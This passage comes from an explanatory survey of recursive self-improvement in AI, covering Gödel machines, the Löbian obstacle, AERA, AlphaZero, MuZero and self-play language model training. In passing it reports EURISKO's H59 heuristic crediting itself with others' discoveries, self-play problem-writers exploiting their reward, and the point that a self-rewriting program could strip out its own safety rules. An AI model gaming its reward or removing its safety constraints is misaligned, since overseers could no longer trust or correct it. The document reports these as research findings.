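The first argument is that every known learner has a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people do not become more intelligent indefinitely. The second argument is that AI programs have shown similar limits. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Hall thought AM and EURISKO had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. The third argument is that a system needs bias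 to learn quickly, meaning it has to favour some explanations over others from the start, but the stronger this bias is, the fewer things the system can learn.

Hall replied that, by this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Like AM, evolution searches, builds something, and then faces a larger space to search. It did not stall, so some way of keeping the search manageable must exist, although nobody fully understands it. He gave more weight to the example of science. One scientist has a limited memory and may never escape a bad assumption, but a community can try many assumptions and eventually find one that fits. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

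The example of science is a reasonable answer to the argument from bias. It is less convincing as proof that improvement has no limit, since Hall observed only that science has no apparent upper bound. The example also implies a slower version of the takeoff Hall defended, because AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before unlimited self-improvement could begin. He treated speed as a separate matter. He expected ten years of hardware progress to make the same human-level program a thousand times faster (about a hundred times, at Yudkowsky's 18 months per doubling), but if a mind can improve only up to some limit, running it faster only means it reaches that limit sooner.

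Yampolskiy surveyed more technical limits. Physics restricts how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, though he conceded that present machines are probably very far from those bounds. Some problems, such as checkers, have an exact solution, so a program that already solves them perfectly cannot improve. Many other problems probably have no practical exact method, however intelligent the solver. These limits rule out infinite improvement, but they allow a machine to become much better than people at research, because research rarely needs perfect solutions.

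He also reported a result by Mahoney that looks more damaging. If each version of a program produces the next without outside help, anyone can reconstruct version *n* from the first version and the number *n*. The *n*th version therefore contains at most about log₂ *n* bits of information that the first did not, which is about 20 bits for the millionth version. But this measures the length of the program's shortest description, not what the program can do. The rules of chess are short, yet a beginner can become an expert by working out their consequences. The bound also does not apply to a system that runs experiments or reads, because such a system takes in information from outside.

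One of Yampolskiy's arguments proves too much, because it implies that a student who can learn calculus already knows it. He reasoned that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, the rewriting is part of its solution, so the program could already solve the problem and has not improved.

His point about testing is harder to answer. A system that designs its successor has to recognise abilities greater than its own, and it has to decide whether a change that makes it better at poker but worse at chess is an improvement. Small errors that do no visible harm can also build up over many versions. Checking is sometimes much easier than inventing, as when a computer times a new program to see whether it is faster, so self-improvement could go further in areas with reliable checks than in general intelligence, which has no single check of that kind.

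### How much depends on the environment

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that people's intelligence depends on their bodies, their upbringing, other people, and civilisation's accumulated tools and knowledge, as well as their brains. A better brain alone would therefore soon reach limits set by its surroundings, and most people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional things. Chollet also pointed to science, which already improves its own tools but, in his view, needs exponentially growing effort just to sustain steady progress.

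The example of chimpanzees shows why this objection is incomplete. People and chimpanzees have shared the same planet, but only people filled it with libraries and laboratories. A new AI would also start with most of what civilisation has written down. Chollet's argument makes it unlikely that a program could achieve much by thinking in isolation, but it is much less clear that a better mind would achieve little in the present environment.

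His claim about science narrows the disagreement to whether an AI can increase its research effort as fast as progress gets harder. If each equal step in progress requires, say, twice as much effort as the last, an AI can keep up the pace only if each step also doubles the effort it can supply. Human researchers cannot double their effort by becoming more capable, but AI developers might, since a more efficient program can run as more copies on the same computers. They would have to keep finding such gains.

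### What later AI bore out

Language models support Yudkowsky's view that a system should learn its concepts from experience, but they count against much of his architecture. Engineers trained one general kind of network to predict text, without writing a modality for code or working out by hand how concepts should combine. This approach is closer to the single simple process he had warned against than to his five levels. His expectation that general ability would have to come before useful self-improvement fits the evidence better. Language models became broadly capable through training that people designed, and only then began to help with AI research.

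Yudkowsky was also closer than Hall to being right about programming. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Being able to read its own code has helped AI less than Yudkowsky hoped. A language model can read the software that runs it, but most of its competence is in its weights, and reading billions of numbers doesn't explain how they produce an answer.

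The evidence also partly supports Hanson. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year, largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs. Hanson had also defended Cyc's premise that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge. Language models have that knowledge, though they get it from pretraining rather than from entries made by hand. Drexler was right that AI could contribute to AI research without one self-rewriting program, but he emphasised specialised services, whereas developers often give many different tasks to the same general model.

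Because improvement no longer has to mean a program editing its source code, Genewein and colleagues divide it into three routes:

- Code and design. AI systems find better network architectures, training methods or chips for their successors. This is the closest to Yudkowsky's seed AI, and the analogy in people is genetic change.

- Data. AI systems produce proofs, tools, notes or worked solutions that save effort later. Developers can train the next model on these, or a system can look them up while it works. The design can stay the same throughout, as human brains largely did while culture grew.

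- Cooperation. Many AI agents divide the work and specialise, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. At present, groups of agents seem to gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is unclear how much specialisation adds.

All three routes can operate with people involved, and Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of the first two probably already do. They leave open whether the process will speed up or stall. Faster digital researchers would still have to wait for large experiments and for factories to make new chips. They might also run out of good ways to tell whether a new system is better than the old one, the problem with testing that Yampolskiy had described. A program could avoid relying on tests by changing itself only when it could prove that the change would help.

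## The Gödel machine and AERA: two specifications for a self-rewriting program

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Ten years later, Schmidhuber and twelve co-authors presented AERA, a design for a program that learns from experience and does not use proofs.

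### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve all of the software, including itself.

The searcher derives its proofs from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others give the initial contents of that memory, the computing resources each instruction uses, the inputs that count as reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The designers also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. A final axiom defines utility, typically the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as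 some short programs print their own source code.

The searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. To count, a proof has to end in a statement of this form, for some time *t*₁ that has not yet passed:

utility of switching to the candidate at *t*₁ > utility of not switching at *t*₁

The machine then waits until *t*₁ and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. The candidate may even change the definition of utility, but only if the change counts as an improvement under the old definition.

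A machine that does not switch keeps searching and may find something better, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of anything the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem uses this fact to show that, if the axioms are consistent (free of contradictions), any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Otherwise the inequality would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it. The machine thus avoids accepting a small gain now that would prevent a bigger one later. The proof also covers all the later rewrites that the first one leads to, so the machine needs no separate program to supervise its self-improvement.

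The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that it will become good at anything. The argument also requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### A rewrite it can prove and one it cannot

Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. Some invented numbers show how the proof might go. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns one unit of reward for each step it spends pressing the lever. Its initial problem solver is a very general learner that spends the first 600,000 steps setting itself up. The searcher generates a candidate that only presses the lever and evaluates switching to it at step 10,000. Switching takes 100 steps, which leaves 989,900 for pressing.

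The searcher only has to show, from the hardware axioms, that finding and installing any other program would take at least 500 steps. The machine could then earn at most 989,500 without switching. This upper bound is enough to justify the switch, so the machine switches. The new program deletes the proof searcher, because searching would take time away from pressing. An optimal rewrite can therefore lead away from general intelligence. Schmidhuber accepted this consequence, and noted that a machine maximises its reward "by becoming dumb" in some uninteresting environments.

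Now suppose there are two levers, and the first press permanently disables the other one. The left lever pays 1 per press. The axioms say that the right lever pays 2 per press if a certain mathematical statement *S* is true and nothing if it is false. They give no probability for *S*. *S* is true, but the axioms are too weak to prove it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. The problem solver is about to press the left lever. A rewrite that made it press the right one would double the reward, but any proof of this would also prove *S*, so the searcher never finds one. The machine also cannot test the right lever first, because that would disable the left one.

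This example is contrived, and Schmidhuber called such cases "pathological". He also argued that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much better. This argument is less convincing for ordinary problems, where people often act on evidence well short of proof. EURISKO's rule of choosing nearly extreme values helped win a tournament, but proving this in advance would have required axioms about the fleets other players would bring. Schmidhuber's machine can reason about probabilities, so it could in principle prove that such a rule was a good bet, but its designers would first have to write down probabilities that supported the proof.

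### The cost of looking for proofs

Even when a proof exists, the machine may not find it in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests programs that generate proofs, and it gives shorter programs a larger share of its time. With *K* possible instructions, a program *l* instructions long gets about 1/*K*ˡ of the time. If that program needs *f* steps to produce the right proof, the searcher can therefore take about *f* × *K*ˡ steps to find the proof.

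With 16 possible instructions, finding a program 20 instructions long that runs for 1,000 steps would take about 10²⁷ steps. A computer carrying out a billion billion steps a second would need almost 40 years. Adding one instruction would raise this to about 600 years.

Schmidhuber could still prove that the searcher is optimal in a standard computer-science sense that disregards constant factors, because *K*ˡ stays the same as the problems get harder. Constant factors do affect utility, so the machine can increase its utility by rewriting its searcher to reduce the constant. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher and its full constant. Designers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, and Schmidhuber left open which ones to add.

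*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the Gödel machine as a theoretical endpoint that Schmidhuber described long before anyone could plausibly try to build one.

### Trusting a successor that is equally strong

Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is only worthwhile if the rewrites it finds are good. To be sure of that, the machine has to show that whatever follows from its axioms is true, because it is relying on proofs it has not yet found.

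A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Löb showed that if a system of axioms and rules of reasoning, *T*, proves the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* also proves *P*. If *T* could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A system can often prove that everything a weaker system proves is true, so a machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms. That successor could approve a still weaker one, and the machines would lose reasoning power with each generation.

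Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

It is unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for every program. Designers could also keep one proof checker fixed and let the system change everything else. This would give up the Gödel machine's most distinctive feature, its ability to rewrite any part of its software, but would still leave a great deal to improve. The obstacle is more serious for a system meant to replace its own standards of proof many times without supervision.

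One way round it is to use probabilities. A system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own judgements almost exactly without running into the contradiction. Paul Christiano and others proposed a version of this in 2013, but it gets round the obstacle only partly. A later attempt in the list of posts on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page has the title "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". (A logical inductor is a program that gradually learns what probabilities to give to mathematical statements.)

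The limited time and memory of real machines do not remove the obstacle by themselves. Löb's theorem concerns provers with unlimited resources, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for provers with limited resources. Work on tiling continues in an unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which derives a bound for an agent that cannot perfectly predict its own future choices. The error in its predictions carries through to the final result without growing, but the agent can tile reliably only if learning reduces that error towards zero.

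### AERA's seed and its models

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a system in the real world never has enough knowledge, time or memory to act optimally. The paper's design, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), only has to do its best with what it has. The researchers, from universities and research institutes in Iceland, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, intended AERA to control machinery such as robots and power grids.

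The designers write a small program they call a seed. It contains a few top-level goals, some basic commands and sensory categories, and hand-written rules that connect the goals to something the system can observe, such as a reward from its owner. A fixed program called the executive runs everything else. The designers also prevent the system from changing how its motivations are managed, so that it cannot remove the constraints they have set. Lenat had taken a similar measure after H59 began to assign itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

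AERA stores nearly all its other knowledge as models, small pieces of code that each link two patterns. One model might link the movement of a hand holding a cube to the movement of the cube. When AERA observes the hand moving, it uses the model forwards to predict where the cube will go. When its goal is to move the cube, it uses the model backwards and makes moving the hand a subgoal. A plan is a chain of such steps. Nivel and colleagues kept the models small because small pieces are easier to replace and reuse, much as Lenat had done with EURISKO's slots.

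AERA builds new models when it achieves a goal in a way it had not predicted, or when a prediction fails. It looks back through recent inputs and guesses that something that came earlier was the cause. Many of these guesses are wrong, so it keeps a score for each model:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A new model that has been right once scores 0.5, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. AERA eventually discards models that do badly or that it hardly uses.

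Nivel and colleagues gave the example of a system looking for a bus to the university. Its model predicts that any bus will go there. The prediction is right for two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates, and wrong for a yellow 14 and a yellow 15. AERA compares the two successes and adds a condition that the bus must be yellow and numbered 19 but can have any plate. If later trips confirm the condition, AERA uses it to replace the separate records of the two buses.

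Limits on time and memory determine which of these things AERA does. The executive divides the work into small jobs and ranks them by urgency, the past reliability of the models involved, and importance to current goals. Low-ranked jobs wait when the computer is busy, and many never run. AERA tries more speculative ideas when the computer has time to spare.

Better models also direct AERA's attention to more relevant events, which helps it build still better models. This feedback does not change the executive or the templates it supplies for equations in new models, and those equations can only be linear. By Bostrom's distinction, AERA is closer to a child machine than to a seed AI. It can also record its own operation and build models of it. The group expected this to eventually let AERA turn routine sequences of steps into faster code, but they did not use the ability in their experiments.

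### Learning to conduct an interview

The group tested a prototype called S1 on conversations between two people, who talked through something like a video call. Each person appeared to the other as an animated figure at a table with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and a speech recogniser transcribed their speech and recorded the time of each word. S1 received all this data in real time. After watching for a while, it took the place of one person and carried on the conversation with a human partner.

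| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One person tells the other to pick up cubes and spheres and where to put them | One person interviews the other about recycling household objects |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar given to S1 |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Errors reported afterwards | None in either role | None in either role |

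For both experiments, S1's seed included commands such as grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of what these commands do. Its main goal was to please the interviewer, which in practice meant getting a "thank you" or another question. For the second experiment, the designers added rewards for both the interviewer and the interviewee whenever the interviewee spoke.

In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could ask for an object to be moved instead of moving it itself. It also learned to point when it said "there", and to take "it" to mean whichever object mattered most to its current goals. In the second, it learned to put words in the right order, to give suitable answers, and to interrupt so that the interview finished within the time limit. It took turns slightly more slowly than people usually do.

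This is a lot to learn from 20 hours of observation, especially without a grammar, but the conversations were quite predictable. The speech recogniser produced many false words, so the designers restricted its output to the 100 permitted ones. Many of the answers seem to have been stock facts, such as how long a glass bottle takes to disintegrate in the sun. S1 also talked to one of the two people it had been watching, and in the first experiment both were developers of the system. The results show that a small seed can acquire a complicated skill by observation, but not that S1 could interview a stranger about another subject, or that it learned its second skill faster because of its first.

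A 2014 paper by the group used the more ambitious name "Bounded Seed-AGI". A 2026 review of self-improving language models cites AERA only in its discussion of safety, as an example of a framework that limits self-modification.

### A formal condition for sustained improvement

That review comes from *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026). They looked for a formal condition under which self-improvement does not peter out, starting from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. Man-made machines usually produce things simpler than themselves, but living things have offspring at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann supposed that there is a critical level of complexity below which each generation is simpler than the last. He designed a self-reproducing machine that contained a description of itself, which it followed to build its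 offspring and also copied for them.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the equivalent for a self-improving program is introspection, meaning the ability to simulate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that such programs exist. For any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does, as if it could read its own source code. If the procedure simulates a program for up to *T* steps, evaluates what happened, and writes a modified version, then by Kleene's theorem some program does all this to itself. The modified version can do the same.

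They conjectured that a program can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. Their theorems support much less. One shows that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program works through all the possibilities in order and an evaluator accepts every change, so the program reaches bad programs as easily as good ones. Another shows that if a program can deliberately rewrite every part of itself without being given its own code, it must contain a complete description of itself. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and real programs can avoid the requirement by reading their source code from a disk.

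They also used Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it performs well enough. They avoided this problem, and the Löbian obstacle, by evaluating only the first *T* steps, but a change may look good for *T* steps and fail afterwards. A program also needs more than *T* steps to record the first *T* steps of its own run. The record therefore ends before the program has started evaluating and modifying itself, which is the part that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

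If Schmidhuber's searcher proposes the changes and a proof checker evaluates them, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The global optimality theorem then applies to it, but so do the limits on what the machine can prove and how long the search takes.

Zhang and colleagues relied on existing studies of language models, which disagree about whether a model has any special access to its own workings. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, but others found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current models have only "quasi-introspection". Even if they are right, this does not show that most self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds because models lack introspection. The loops would also level off if easy gains ran out or if the loops failed to separate good changes from bad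 ones.

Their condition also concerns what a program can read and rewrite, whereas compounding depends on *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. A program could have a perfect description of itself and still have a *k* of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues noted that meeting the condition does not guarantee better performance.

Their argument about safety is stronger. If a program can rewrite all of its code, it can also remove any safety rule in that code, along with any part meant to protect the rule. A rule that must hold unconditionally therefore needs something outside the program to enforce it.

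The practical systems in their review have mostly replaced proofs with tests. With an outside test, a program also doesn't have to determine what counts as an improvement, but it can improve only in ways the test can detect.

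## AlphaZero: learning from nothing inside one kind of task

The rules of a board game determine who has won, which gives a learning program an outside test of its play. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, relied on this when they built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It started from random weights and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by the same group, gave a fuller evaluation.

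### How the loop works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, which suggests what to play, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. During training, the search ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and passes the resulting value back to the moves that led there.

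The search chooses which line to follow by scoring the moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified form is

score = *Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value the search has found after the move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. The search has run *N* simulations from the position, and *n* of them tried this move. A move with a high *P* gets a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search also tries other moves.

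The search can override the network's initial preference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After 100 simulations, 80 have gone through A, with an average value of 0.45, and 10 through B, with an average of 0.60. A now scores 0.54 and B scores 0.71, so the next simulation follows B. If B's average stays at 0.60, B will end up with about 600 of the 800 simulations.

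AlphaZero picks its move in proportion to these counts and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position, training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

(plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large). The squared part pulls the network's value *v* towards the actual result. The sum over possible moves pulls the network's probability *p* for each move towards *π*, the share of simulations that the move received. This sum is the penalty used in pretraining, with *π* in place of the next word. In the example, training would raise B's probability from 0.1 towards 0.75. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with better move probabilities and can use its 800 simulations to look further ahead.

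At first the network's outputs are random, so improvement has to start from the ends of games. Some simulations reach checkmate, which is scored correctly under the rules however bad the network is. The network learns to value positions just before a mate, the search can then use those values from further back, and accurate judgements gradually spread towards the opening. AlphaZero counts as real bootstrapping because everything it learns follows from the rules, without anyone showing it a good move.

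The gains also compound, because a better player produces better games to learn from, and people take no part once a run has started. But the learning rule, the search and the network design stay as the engineers wrote them, so AlphaZero gets better at the game but not at learning games. By Bostrom's distinction, it is a child machine rather than a seed AI, although it needs no teacher.

### The matches

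Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Each run took 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions per step, or about 2.9 billion positions.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish, a 2016 computer champion | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program |
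| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |
| Network's input | 8 × 8 grid, 119 layers | 9 × 9 grid, 362 layers | 19 × 19 grid, 17 layers |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

The programs ran on different hardware, which makes a perfectly fair match impossible. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, and it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won matches that started from popular human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 computer championship. Good had worried about programs that win from memorised openings, and these matches make it unlikely that AlphaZero won that way. They are a milder test, though, than shuffling the pieces on the back rank.

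AlphaZero learned chess quickly, but it needed far more games than a person could play. Silver and colleagues reported 44 million games of self-play for chess, roughly 200 times as many as someone would play at ten games a day for sixty years.

### What the designers supplied

The 2017 paper lists the knowledge the designers built in. The most important item is the exact rules, which worked as a perfect simulator. The search could try any move and get the true next position, the legal replies, and the winner if the game was over. The designers also laid out the network's inputs and outputs as grids that matched the board, with extra layers for special rules such as castling. They scaled the random noise used for exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and cut off games that went on too long. Almost everything else was the same for all three games.

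The rest of what AlphaZero needed came from the games themselves. Both players see the whole board, every game has a clear result, and playing another game takes only computing time. During the chess run, AlphaZero finished about 1,400 games a second.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general method could also be strong. Only the training method was general, however. The researchers trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so what AlphaZero learned from chess did not help it with shogi. A chess network cannot take a shogi position as input because its grid is the wrong size and has too few layers, and its output cannot represent most shogi moves. Padding the grids to the same size would not solve the problem, because the weights would still be tuned to chess pieces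 such as bishops and pawns. DeepMind acknowledged in its public account, *AlphaZero* (2018), that AI systems often fail at "even slightly modified tasks", and considered one algorithm for three games an important step towards fixing this.

### MuZero learns its own simulator

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, does all of this with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board, or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state.

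Training follows five moves from a stored game and adjusts all three parts until the predicted rewards, values and probabilities come close to what the game and the search produced. The hidden state only has to hold the information used to make these predictions, so it need not resemble the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no simulator to search with. In Go, MuZero's learned model still worked as well as the true rules when the search ran about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move, probably because the model was less accurate.

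So MuZero no longer needs the rules to plan ahead, but it still needs to practise on the real game, which supplies the legal moves in the current position and the score. It also needs a lot of practice. The main version used 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that re-analysed old games with its latest weights needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still seven times that of human testers.

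### Absolute Zero sets its own problems

Programming shares one useful property with board games, because a computer can check an answer by running it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to train a language model on problems that the model itself had written. Each problem consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that reverses a list and drops the first item. Given [3, 1, 4], it returns [1, 3]. This yields three kinds of question:

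- Deduction: given the program and [3, 1, 4], predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and [1, 3], find an input that produces it. [3, 1, 9] works just as well as the original.
- Induction: given inputs and outputs, write the program.

The same model proposes the problems and solves them. When it proposes, its prompt includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. Python runs each proposed program and discards any that fail. The model then attempts each problem several times, and Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model solves a problem in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − *s*, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved once earns 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems that are almost too hard, including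 any that the model solved by a lucky guess, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

The training raised average maths scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights, and by 15.2 for a version of the same size with more training on code. Across maths and coding together, the best results were 1.8 points above those of earlier models trained on problems people had collected. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

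The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the problems used in this last stage. The model had already learned Python, English and a good deal of mathematics in pretraining. AlphaZero could start from random weights because random legal moves still produce some wins and losses. A language model with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so Absolute Zero would have nothing to reward.

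The maths gains are the best evidence of what the training added. This training used only code, so it probably didn't teach the model new mathematical facts. More likely, the model got better at using what it had already learned, for example by working step by step or trying several possibilities, and Zhao and colleagues saw more of this as training went on. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models, the coding version began 3.6 points behind the other in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of training.

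This fits a view from earlier work, reported in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), that self-improvement "sharpens" a model towards answers it already found likely. Sharpening can be valuable, since a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five may come to solve it nearly every time. But it stops helping when the model has no good answers left to make more likely. Benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of Absolute Zero's gain was sharpening and how much was new skill.

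### Why self-set problems run dry

Later systems extended this approach. In R-Zero, a "challenger" and a "solver" start as copies of one model and train against each other. Agent0 trains tool-using models in a similar way. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes collapse as the default outcome unless the choice of problems entering the training data is controlled and the reward is tied to reality.

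Researchers have found several ways for the loop to fail. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which the problems within a batch differ but later batches may repeat old ones, or differently worded problems may exercise the same skill. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a study that attributes the plateau in long runs to the problem-writer learning to exploit its reward, much as H59 did in EURISKO. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a self-play coding task and concludes that many loops produce more data without giving the next round more to learn. It suggests making the model larger as it learns, exploiting differences in strength between its roles, and bringing in outside material.

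AlphaZero avoids most of these problems because it plays a fixed game against itself. Its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is, so the difficulty rises as it improves, and it cannot make winning easier by choosing a different game. A model that writes its own problems has to find the right difficulty in a vast range of possible programs, and its reward for doing so is only a rough measure of what is worth learning.

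Outside material helps, but using it gives up part of the original aim. SPICE, another self-play system, draws its problems from collections of documents, and *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves it dependent on text that people wrote.

### Experience of the world as the source

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data gave language models their breadth, but they expected superhuman ability to come from agents that learn mainly by acting. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, these agents would use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions, as MuZero does, and would keep adapting for months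 or years. AlphaZero's weights, by contrast, were fixed before it played its matches.

Both men have since founded companies on this idea. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reported that Silver's Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established product. The company takes AlphaZero as its main model. In July, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

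Sutton and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep correcting itself while in use. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes them calling synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, AlphaZero is weak evidence that either company can do what it hopes to, because AlphaZero trained in a perfect simulator.

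The main objection to this approach is that many tasks have no clear reward. Developers can check who won a chess game or what a program outputs, but they have no such check for whether a business plan is wise or an essay is good. They often have another language model judge such work, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence then limits what a model can learn from the reward.

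Silver and Sutton reply that rewards should come from what happens in the environment. *Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience* reports that they contrast this with "human prejudgement", in which a person rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. A health assistant, for instance, could earn reward when its user's blood pressure falls, whether or not an expert liked the advice. This would let it discover good advice that experts would have rejected.

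Using a measurement addresses the worry about the judge's competence, but somebody still has to choose what to measure. An assistant rewarded only for lower blood pressure might recommend too much medication. The results also arrive slowly. A change in diet may take months to show up in someone's blood pressure, and other things in their life will have changed by then.

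## Models trained on a child's share of experience

AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and language models are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children need far less data. By age two, they understand about 300 words, mostly nouns, picked up largely from everyday talk. The difference may come partly from what children experience and partly from how they learn. To separate the two, researchers have trained networks on data much closer to what a child gets.

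### Sixty-one hours from one child

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used video from a camera that one child wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of it they took 600,000 frames and paired them with 37,500 transcribed utterances. This is about 1 per cent of the time the child was awake, but probably a larger share of the words he heard. The transcripts contain 225,000 words. By an estimate that Vong and colleagues cite, children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so the network received about 2 to 7 per cent of the child's total for those 19 months. (Their own footnote gives 0.8 to 2.2 per cent, which doesn't follow from these figures.)

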